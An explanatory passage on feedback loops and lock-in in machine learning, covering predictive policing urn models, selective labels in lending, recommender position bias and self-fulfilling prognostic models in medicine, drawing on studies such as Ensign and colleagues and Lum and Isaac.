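# Feedback loops and lock-in in machine learning: models that shape the data they later classify

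## How a deployed model comes to shape its own data

A feedback loop in machine learning occurs when a model's output affects data that the same model, or a successor, later receives. Such loops are common because people react to predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) lists election polls, epidemic forecasts, credit scores, online recommendations and AI assistants among the predictions that people react to. These reactions then become part of the data that engineers use to build the next model. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes the distribution of the data it is meant to predict.

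A feedback loop makes it hard to know whether a model is right. People usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but in a feedback loop the predictions help cause what happened. Some loops gradually eliminate a model's mistakes, while others preserve a mistake for as long as the system runs by continually producing new data that seem to support it.

### One loan application

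Suppose a baker applies for a $10,000 loan to buy a second oven. The lender sees only people who, like the baker, decide to apply. Many people who would be good borrowers never apply, some because the same lender turned down a relative. The lender's past decisions therefore help determine who applies, before a model assesses anyone.

The baker's real capacity to repay depends on the bread, the rent, the baker's health and many other things that nobody can look up. The lender can measure only stand-ins such as income, existing debts and a credit score, which are called features in machine learning. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), whose account of the pipeline this example follows, strictly separates the real attribute from its measurements. The distinction matters because a decision can change a person's credit score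 without changing their capacity to repay.

A model turns the features into a prediction, say a 94% chance that the baker repays, and the lender then uses the prediction to make a decision. The simplest decision rule, described in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), is to lend if the predicted probability exceeds a fixed threshold. That threshold can be set by profit. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), the simulated lender earns the interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. With an interest rate r, this lender breaks even when the probability of repayment is 1/(1 + r). At 10% interest the threshold is about 91%, so the baker gets the loan.

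Later the lender records whether the baker repaid or defaulted, and adds that outcome and the baker's features to its files as a new row. If it had refused the loan, it would have no outcome to add, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender then builds the next model from the enlarged files.

During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender then uses the model to classify each new applicant as "will repay" or "will default". Retraining means repeatedly fitting the model to newly collected data and deploying the result. Hardt describes retraining as the one way of coping that is always available.

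A model's learned representation is what it has extracted from data and keeps. This includes its weights, the lists of numbers it computes to represent customers or products, and the labels and scores it has assigned. Scores count because one like the baker's 94% can stay in a customer database, and feed other decisions, long after the lender has switched off the model that produced it.

### Open loops and closed loops

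Pagan and colleagues take their vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of systems that change over time. In an open loop, inputs pass through a chain of steps and the output has no effect on any earlier step. In a closed loop, the output becomes an input to an earlier step. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet are an example of an open loop because, as the sociologist Merton (1948) noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, they do not influence its orbit.

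Retraining alone does not close a feedback loop. If a lender somehow learned whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it refused, its files would grow and its model would change, but its decisions would not affect which records entered the files. Pagan and colleagues class this as an open loop with memory with respect to the training data.

Standard practice in machine learning mostly assumes an open loop. An engineer trains a model on some old records and tests it on the rest. Palit and colleagues point out that the usual credit datasets are snapshots from a single, fixed acceptance rule, so they contain no information about how applicants would respond to a different rule. More records of the same sort cannot fix this. Trying out harmful rules on real borrowers is indefensible, and fair-lending law is also an obstacle, so researchers often study closed loops in simulation,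 where they have to specify in advance how people react. A simulation can show that a loop is able to produce some result, but not how often real lenders get that result.

### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the step of the pipeline that the decision affects. They checked the scheme against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and could classify every example.

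- In a sampling loop, the decision changes who turns up. People whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it, and the recordings that still come in are from speakers it already understood.
- In an individual loop, the decision changes what people are really like, as when a news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions.
- In a feature loop, the decision changes the measurements. A borrower who gets a loan and repays it ends up with a higher credit score.
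- In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result before anyone records it: a lender charges a risky customer more, and the larger payments make default more likely.
- In an ML model loop, the decision settles which cases enter the training data. A hiring model learns only about the skills of people the firm hired, much as a predictive policing system receives crime reports only from the neighbourhoods that officers patrol.

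The outcome loop is the least intuitive of these, so here is an example with invented numbers. A florist applies to the same lender, and the model predicts an 86% chance of repayment, which is too low for the lender to break even at 10% interest. At 20% interest the break-even point falls to about 83%, so the lender offers the florist a loan at that rate. But the higher payments are harder to meet, and the real chance of repayment at 20% is only 80%. The lender loses money on florists like this one and records more defaults than it expected. After retraining, the model rates florists lower, and the next florist gets an even worse offer or none at all. The lender's records are accurate, but they don't show how florists would have fared at 10%.

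In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest partly remedying this case by making the interest rate one of the model's inputs, so that it predicts default at a given rate. They consider it harder to deal with customers who rearrange their finances because they know a model will assess them. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial. These loops can change only a person's features, as when someone opens extra credit lines to look better on paper, or they can change the person, as when a student studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule.

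Lending can contain all five loops at once. The baker's loan pays for an oven, which makes the baker better able to repay the next loan. It also changes the baker's credit score, adds a row to the files and perhaps encourages another baker to apply. Palit and colleagues' simulated economy combines several of these effects. Approved borrowers who repay grow wealthier, the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, and groups that are repeatedly refused apply less. When the researchers trained the lender to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When they trained it to equalise wealth instead, nearly everyone got a loan at some point. The researchers chose the rule by which refusals discourage people, so these percentages describe their simulated economy, not a real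 one. The lender in the first case met its fairness target early on, but the target measured approval rates only among creditworthy applicants, so women who had stopped applying did not count against it.

### Loops that reduce error and loops that add it

Small simulations by Pagan and colleagues suggest that feedback is not always bad for models. They simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one item to recommend, and a model that predicts from past clicks whether each user is interested.

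In one run, both groups were equally interested on average, but the platform's initial measurements underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loop corrected this error because each recommendation gave users a chance to click, and each click updated the measurement. After 50,000 steps, the underestimate had almost disappeared.

A sampling loop did the opposite. The first group was now the more interested one. Users who got no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. The second group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. Because the platform started out almost evenly split, the imbalance came from the arrangement itself, not from an early bias against the group that the loop magnified.

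Feedback loops also differ in direction. A reinforcing loop makes a prediction more likely to come true, as in Hardt's example of a recommendation that users click on because the model ranked it highly. In a self-cancelling loop, the prediction makes itself less likely to come true. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that shows a crowd leaving a concert a small country road as the fastest way home, and the road jams because enough drivers take it. Self-cancellation is sometimes the intended result. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, mention hospital models that flag patients likely to need readmission so that staff can follow up and prevent it.

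Engineers call reinforcing loops positive and self-cancelling ones negative, which causes confusion because other people use the same words to mean good and bad. For example, Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses "negative" for a loop in which prison cuts people off from finance and so drives them back to crime, though an engineer would call that loop positive because it reinforces itself.

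Knowing whether a loop reinforces or cancels a change also isn't enough to predict where it ends up. A reinforcing loop is certain to grow without limit only in a linear system, where effects stay proportional to causes at any size. Most real quantities have a limit. In another of the platform simulations, recommendations strengthened whatever interest a user already had, and opinions drifted to the two extremes and stayed there. A self-cancelling loop may never settle. The navigation app could send everyone to the country road, detect the jam, send everyone back to the main road, and keep alternating all evening.

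### Three forms of lock-in

Feedback loops cause lasting trouble when they lead to lock-in, a state that persists even though a better one exists. Lock-in arises from path dependence, self-confirming error or switching costs, and each needs a different fix.

Path dependence means that the end state of a process depends on where it started or on early chance events. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence as one whose eventual outcome can be strongly influenced by remote events, including accidents. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, an economy can become locked in to a path that is "not necessarily efficient".

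Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the working paper behind that article, shows the mechanism most clearly. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, and each kind prefers a different one of two technologies. Both technologies become more useful with every adopter. At first everyone buys their favourite. Eventually, by chance, enough buyers of one kind arrive to put their technology so far ahead that even people who would have preferred the other choose it, and from then on its lead only grows. A small subsidy for the other technology is then not enough to close the gap. An observer who knew everyone's tastes could calculate each technology's odds but could not predict which would win. Much the same conditions hold for a recommender that ranks songs by past plays.

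Path dependence can be harmless. In Arthur's other example, drivers on an island must settle on one side of the road, and either side works. Path dependence counts as lock-in only when the process could have led to a better outcome.

A self-confirming error is a false belief that a system reaches and keeps because its own actions produce data that agree with it. The idea descends from Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, a false definition of a situation that prompts behaviour that makes it true. In his example, a solvent bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and all withdraw their money at once. The rumour is then true, and whoever spread it can cite the failure as proof, which Merton called a "reign of error". It is still false that the bank failed because it was already insolvent, since it would have survived without the rumour.

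A system may develop a self-confirming error from every starting point, including a good one, and chance need not play any part. In the last of the platform simulations by Pagan and colleagues, a recommendation raised the probability of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by as much. The model began without bias, but the platform retrained it on clicks that the recommendations had shifted, so its predictions came to match those clicks and drifted away from users' real interest. After about 10,000 steps the drift stopped, with the model overestimating one group's interest by roughly 0.2 and underestimating the other's by the same amount.

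Someone has to act against the belief to expose such an error, because more data of the same kind won't. Merton gave an example from American labour history. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. In industries where the unions had since admitted them, Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared, which showed that exclusion had been causing the strikebreaking used to justify it.

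Switching costs lead people to keep an old version even when they know of a better one, because other records and systems depend on it and replacing it is expensive. David's account of the typewriter keyboard is mostly about this. Touch typing came in during the late 1880s on machines with the QWERTY layout. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

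Researchers disagree about whether QWERTY is the worse layout. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient answers to the needs and technical problems of their own settings. If Kay is right, the keyboard is a poor example of lock-in, though retraining a typist takes just as much work either way. Switching also takes work in machine learning, where a company that has stored millions of items in one model's numerical format must convert them all before it can use a better model.

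## When decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

A selective label is an outcome known only for cases in which a decision allowed someone to observe it. Lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant, employers see job performance only among the people they hire, police patrols discover crimes only where they are sent, and parole boards see reoffending only among the prisoners they release.

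Missing outcomes would do little harm if they were missing at random. A lender that refused one applicant in ten by lottery would have less data, but the data would still represent its applicants. In practice, the lender refuses the applicants its model predicts will have bad outcomes, so nobody can check those predictions. In policing, the gaps are also harder to detect. A lender can see from a refused applicant's form that the outcome is missing, but in records of what patrols found, a street that no officer visited looks the same as a safe one.

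### Two districts and one officer

Predictive policing uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the practice with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. The urn contains a red ball for every crime on file in district A and a black ball for every crime on file in district B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the corresponding district. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

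The fraction of red balls is both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes to A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match crime, so that a district with 30% of the crime gets 30% of the patrols. They simplify the task by assuming that the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate in both districts. The model leaves out prejudice and careless record-keeping, so any mismatch comes from the loop between the estimate and the patrols.

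Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, so the correct share is 50%, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because earlier patrols favoured A. The next crime the officer finds has a 60% chance of being in A, which would raise the red share to 61/101, or 60.4%, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would lower it to 60/101, or 59.4%. The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. New evidence therefore does not tend to move the estimate towards 50%, on that day or any later one, whatever the share has become.

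Each new ball also changes the red share less than the one before. A crime in A moves the share by 0.4 percentage points when the urn holds 100 balls, but by only 0.004 points when it holds 10,000. The share fluctuates for a while and then settles.

Ensign and colleagues apply a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund to show that the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from Beta(nA, nB), where nA and nB are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Its mean is nA/(nA + nB), and its variance is nA·nB/[(nA + nB)²(nA + nB + 1)]. For 60 and 40 balls, that gives a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, and about one run in fifty ends with less than half of the patrols in A. More crime fills the urn faster but does not change the distribution of final shares.

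The size of the starting file matters. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which is an extreme case of path dependence. With 600 and 400 balls, the standard deviation of the final share falls to 0.015, so a department with long records preserves its old split almost exactly. A larger starting file therefore makes an error in the original split more likely to persist, although statisticians usually expect more data to bring them closer to the truth.

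The system goes wrong because it counts the crimes found in each district but not the visits made there. Sixty crimes in 600 visits is the same rate as 40 crimes in 400 visits, but the urn contains only the 60 and the 40. If an officer chose a district by coin toss each day, both would get about the same number of visits, and the crime counts alone would show that the rates were equal.

### When one district has slightly more crime

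Now suppose that a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B does so 11% of the time. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. The chance that the next ball is black depends on the number of black balls multiplied by B's crime rate, so the ratio of black to red among new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio in the urn.

If the urn starts out evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are black, which is correct. But those balls go into the urn and change where the officer goes. By the time the urn is 52.4% black, 54.8% of new balls are black, because the officer visits B more often and B also has more crime, so the department has counted B's extra crime twice. Since the mix of new balls is always more lopsided than the urn, the process can only end when one colour has taken over. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B with probability 1, and that a head start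 for A only delays this.

That theorem describes the infinite long run, and convergence can be extremely slow. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, a typical run needs about 7,000 discovered crimes before B's share reaches even 60%. This takes nearly two centuries, because the lone officer finds a crime roughly every ten days. For districts this similar, the Beta distribution is a much better guide to any period that matters to a police chief, and the practical problem is that the department keeps its old split. Runaway concentration requires a larger gap in crime rates or a system that discards or discounts old data.

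### Oakland in the urn

Ensign and colleagues tested a case with both, using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They paired the district that had the most recorded incidents with the district that had the second most, and then with one chosen at random. The three districts started with 609, 379 and 7 balls, one for each past incident on file. Their assumed true rates were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a system that trains only on recent records. They ran each simulation 1,000 times over 1,000 days, and report similar results when balls did not disappear.

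In both comparisons, the urn ended up sending almost every patrol to the busiest district, although the correct shares were 56.7% and 61.0%. Against the runner-up, the busiest district started with 62% of the balls and ended with nearly all of them, so the loop made the error much worse. Against the random district, it already had 99% at the start, so the simulation mostly shows that the urn never corrected the initial error.

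Real crime files also contain incidents that residents report, and a resident can phone the police from a district with no patrol in it. Ensign and colleagues therefore ran the simulation again, giving equal weight to discovered and reported crimes. The urn then comes to rest where the busiest district's share of patrols, s, equals its share of new entries:

s = (s·d₁ + r₁) / [s·d₁ + r₁ + (1 − s)·d₂ + r₂]

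Here d₁ and d₂ are the rates at which patrols discover crime in the two districts, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which residents report it. Solving the equation for each pair gives the last column below.

| Share of patrols going to | Share of balls at the start | Correct share | Result with discovered crimes only | Result with residents' reports added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's busiest district, against the runner-up | 62% | 56.7% | near 100% | about 60% |
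| Oakland's busiest district, against a random one | 99% | 61.0% | near 100% | about 66% |
| District B (11%), against district A (10%) | 50% | 52.4% | 100%, eventually | about 54% |

Crime reports from residents stop the runaway feedback. The urn still settles on a wrong share, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, but a department that sends 60% of its patrols to a district that should get 57% has a small problem. The starting file also stops affecting the final share, because the equation does not contain it. These results depend on residents reporting crime at the true rate in every district, whether or not they see police around.

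The urn is also simpler than the software that police departments bought. PredPol, for years one of the best-known commercial systems in the United States, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. It divides a city into squares and estimates the crime rate in each as λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)). Here μ is a constant background rate, and each recorded crime, at time tᵢ, adds risk that fades over time, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites a writer named Haskins on why applying this model to crime is risky. Seismographs are everywhere, so scientists detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but nothing comparable exists for crime.

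Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, retraining it daily on the last 180 days of discovered crimes. Patrol shares swung wildly from one simulated year to the next and did not settle near the correct values. Adding residents' reports did not seem to fix this. The urn model failed differently, with one area's share of patrols rising steadily to 100%.

### Discarding records to repair the loop

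Let p be the share of patrols that go to A, and let λA and λB be the crime rates in A and B. The officer adds a red ball with probability p·λA and a black ball with probability (1 − p)·λB, so the records depend on where patrols go as well as on crime rates. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by having the officer draw another ball after finding a crime and record the crime only if the two colours differ. A crime in A is then recorded with probability p·λA·(1 − p), and a crime in B with probability (1 − p)·λB·p. The common factor p(1 − p) cancels, so new records arrive in the ratio λA to λB.

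If 90% of patrols go to a district, the department discards 90% of the crimes those patrols discover. Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and an officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After the department discards 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's, nine remain from each. The department keeps all of the residents' reports because they don't depend on where the officer went.

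The repaired urn converged to the correct shares for both Oakland pairs. With the same filter on its input, PredPol produced noisy predictions that fluctuated around the correct shares. A department can apply this method without knowing how the vendor's software works, but it wastes data, since the example above keeps only 18 crimes out of 100. Ensign and colleagues point out that a department could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to the patrol rate, as survey statisticians do when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

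The repair works only if patrols find crime at the true rate in every district. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption one of their most crucial, and concede that their solution might not work without it. The repair corrects for how often officers visit a district, but not for what they do there. If officers in A record twice as many offences per visit as officers in B because they stop more people for the same conduct, the repaired system will send two-thirds of the patrols to A forever, even if the two districts have equal crime.

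*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) used anonymised phone locations from 2017 to follow nearly 10,000 police officers in 21 large American cities. The researchers counted someone as an officer if their phone left home, went to a police station, moved around the city, returned to the station and then went home. Officers spent 3.6% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional 10 percentage points in its share of Black residents, and most of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for income, homicides and other neighbourhood characteristics.

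In the six cities that published arrest locations, differences in the time officers spent in a place accounted for about 55% of the gap in arrests between Black and white neighbourhoods, after similar adjustments. The remaining 45% came from officers making more arrests per hour in Black neighbourhoods. The repair by Ensign and colleagues addresses the 55% but leaves the 45% in the data. Some of that 45% could reflect differences in crime that the adjustments missed, but a department that wants to use the repair has to know how much, and it can't work that out from its own arrest records.

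Relying entirely on victims' reports avoids the patrol loop but has a similar problem. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites US Bureau of Justice Statistics figures showing that victims report 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Reporting rates also vary by place. If residents report 60% of crimes in one district and 30% in another, equal crime produces twice as many records in the first. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents that covered how often people were victims of crime and how often they reported it to the police. The predicted hot spots moved away from some districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where people reported more. Retraining does not make this error grow, but it won't remove it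 either.

### What happened in real cities

For their original study, Lum and Isaac needed a measure of crime that didn't come from the police, so that they could test whether police records misrepresent crime. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about drug use. They combined the survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

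Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the police data, even without feedback. To study feedback, they assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to crime being concentrated in the places it had already picked. The speed of this feedback loop depends on the assumed 20%.

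PredPol objected that it used neither arrests nor drug offences to make predictions. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the Oakland data included reports that never led to an arrest, and that the argument applies to any unrepresentative police record. This is a fair defence of the claim that police data are biased, but a weaker defence of the feedback loop, because burglary victims will usually phone the police regardless of where officers were patrolling.

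In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed the one well-known experiment on real streets, a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know which had picked them. Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the result.

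They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those boxes also had much more crime, so arrests per crime did not rise. The rate was 10.3% under the analysts and 10.7% under the algorithm in the Southwest division, 7.0% and 5.6% in North Hollywood, and 14.9% and 8.5% in Foothill.

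This is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it shows very little about feedback. The algorithm's inputs were reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so the extra arrests never went back into it. The experiment also switched between the algorithm and the analysts from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the department's files would have affected both. And if the analysts' maps were already biased, an equally biased algorithm would pass this test. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests were biased overall, and that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds in arrests or offences that depend on police discretion.

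*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the feedback loop itself. Jabri studied a large American jurisdiction that regularly used PredPol, which marks areas of predicted crime as boxes on a map. On 20 November 2019, the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used for the predictions. The boxes moved, but officers did not know why, and the software kept calculating in the background where the old boxes would have been. Jabri could therefore compare patrolled and unpatrolled places with similar predicted risk.

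Being on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Reported traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was only suggestive. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. If a system learns from burglaries and its patrols deter burglars, each patrol reduces the data that would send officers back, but if it learns from offences that officers find by looking for them, each patrol adds to that data.

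Research on ordinary patrols has produced roughly similar results. A review of 17 studies, which the College of Policing summarises in *Increasing police patrols over large areas* (2025), found that extra patrols reduced property crime by 18% and violent crime by 11%, while recorded drug and disorder offences rose by 23%. Only three studies covered drugs and disorder, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Extra patrols don't always deter crime, either. *Police Patrols and Crime* (2018) used GPS devices worn by officers to study a scheme covering more than 6,000 small areas, and found that patrols increased with no corresponding drop in crime.

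Some researchers have designed their studies to avoid the loop. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, selected hot spots using only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby. This seems like the obvious precaution, and its only drawback is losing the ability to predict drug crime.

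Recent work also casts doubt on whether sophisticated algorithms are the cause. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed real crime records from Baltimore for 300 simulated days. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to the places where recent crimes were densest. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighbourhood, and two had a 75% chance. Only detected or reported crimes entered the next day's data.

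Both methods spread patrols more unevenly over time. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last beyond the 300 days. When trained on all types of crime, both methods drifted towards sending more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. A feedback loop magnifies whatever imbalance the local records contain, and Baltimore's records differ from Oakland's.

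Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, but police still use software to choose whom to look at. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that scans licence-plate records and flags vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. Officers who search a flagged car learn whether it contained anything illegal, but they don't learn this about the cars that drove past. If the agency trains its system on the results of those stops, it will recreate the feedback loop in the urn model, with drivers in place of districts.

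The theory is sound, but the field evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. None of these field studies followed a police department for years as it retrained a model on crimes its own patrols had discovered. The risk of a feedback loop is greatest for drug, traffic and disorder offenses, where police activity generates much of the record. For burglary and robbery, unequal reporting by victims looks like the bigger problem.

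### Applicants the lender refused

Unlike the police department, the lender counts loans as well as repayments, so it calculates a repayment rate, and lending more to bakers does not by itself make bakers look better. But it has no repayment data on people to whom it never lends.

The lender from the earlier example breaks even at a 91% chance of repayment. Suppose its model makes two errors of the same size: it predicts 94% for café owners, whose true rate is 88%, and 88% for carpenters, whose true rate is 94%. The lender approves the café owners, loses money, retrains the model and stops approving them. It refuses the carpenters, so it never learns that they would have repaid more often than predicted. Retraining therefore corrects the optimistic error but not the pessimistic one. After enough rounds, most of the errors left in such a model will be pessimistic, and none of those will show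 up when the lender checks its predictions against its loans.

Bad luck can create the same error without any initial bias. If the lender makes 20 trial loans to carpenters and then goes by the observed repayment rate, two defaults would put that rate at 90%, just below the threshold, and the lender would stop lending to carpenters for good. With a true repayment rate of 94%, two or more defaults in 20 loans happen about a third of the time. If good luck makes café owners look safer than they are, the lender keeps lending to them, and the next few defaults correct the estimate.

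Human judgement can distort the records in the other direction. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper, and a loan officer interviews them all. She approves 60, of whom 95% repay, and refuses 40, of whom only 70% would have repaid. She does not record her impressions in the file. A model trained on that file learns that people with these features repay 95% of the time, but the true figure for all 100 is 85%. If the lender then replaces her with the model, the model will approve everyone and the lender will lose money.

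The correction used for the urn does not work for a lender with a fixed threshold. It adjusts each record for the probability that the decision let it into the file, but below the threshold that probability is zero, so there are no records to reweight. Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have done, which is called reject inference. These estimates usually assume that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar recorded characteristics, and that assumption fails in the example with the loan officer. The lender needs real outcomes for refused applicants, such as those from another lender's records or from a few loans granted at random.

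### Items that nobody sees

A recommender system decides millions of times a day which items not to show. A music service with a huge catalogue might show a listener 20 songs. It learns whether the listener clicks on those 20, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the others. Pagan and colleagues note that even the time a user spends looking at an item depends on what the system suggested, whether or not recommendations change anyone's tastes.

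The urn model applies here with almost no changes. Suppose two songs are equally good, one has 60 plays and the other 40, and the service recommends them in proportion to past plays. The first song's long-run share of plays is then a draw from Beta(60, 40), which does not depend on the songs' quality. If the service instead always recommends the current leader, the second song is even worse off, because it stops getting plays altogether.

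Even among displayed items, users notice the top of a list more than the bottom, so an item's clicks depend partly on its position, an effect called position bias. In a simple model, the chance of a click is the chance that a user notices the item multiplied by the chance that a user who notices it wants it. Suppose users notice the top slot 60% of the time and the fifth slot 10% of the time. An article in the top slot that half of the users who notice it want gets 30 clicks per 100 displays. A better article in the fifth slot, which 80% would want, gets 8. A ranking model trained on raw clicks scores the worse article nearly four times as high and keeps it at the top, where it collects more clicks that reinforce the error.

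Dividing each article's clicks by the chance that users notice its slot corrects the comparison, giving 30/0.6 = 50 and 8/0.1 = 80. Ensign and colleagues suggest the same inverse weighting for patrols, and it has the same weaknesses here. The service must know how often users notice each slot, and it can't determine this from clicks alone because ignoring an item and never seeing it leave the same record. When that chance is small, a small error in estimating it also changes the score a lot. If users notice the fifth slot 20% of the time instead of 10%, the article there should have scored 40, and the correction has put the two articles in the wrong order. The method also can't score an item that the service never displayed, because there is no click data for it.

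In simulations that Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt published in 2018, users' choices became more alike when a recommender learned from people who were already following its recommendations, but this did not make the recommendations more useful to them. A recommender company can study its own feedback loop much more easily than a police department can, because it can reorder a list for a small share of users and count the clicks, and a bad song recommendation wastes only a few seconds of the listener's time.

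## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A lender that refuses a loan has no repayment outcome to record, whereas a hospital can usually record whether a patient survived, whichever treatment the doctors chose. But when doctors use a prediction to choose the treatment, their choice can change the outcome. The hospital then records what happened after the prediction, not what would have happened without it.

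The change can go in either direction. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical case of each. In one, a hospital rations ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, by withholding it from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant is given a 9% chance, doesn't get ECMO and dies. After five years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts a 0% chance of survival. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't notice because it no longer gives them the treatment.

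In the other case, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop. The warning led to the treatment that prevented the drop, but in the records it looks like a false alarm. The readmission models mentioned earlier have the same problem whenever follow-up care prevents a readmission.

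A prediction can also spoil the evidence without changing the outcome. Suppose doctors predict that a patient will die and withdraw treatment, but the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls this an "operative" prophecy because it affects only how the patient dies. It calls the prophecy "transformative" if the patient could have lived with treatment. Both cases leave the same record, so doctors can't learn from it whether treatment was futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction.

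### How a model can look better while patients do worse

Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". When the outcome is death, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

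*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a model's AUC can rise because doctors used it to make a bad decision. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate.

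In this example with invented numbers, the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gives everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. The model correctly predicts these survival rates, so the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, and without it only 20 of those 100 patients survive. Under the new rule, 20 more patients die within six months, and the centre treats only the slow group, whose survival radiotherapy does not improve.

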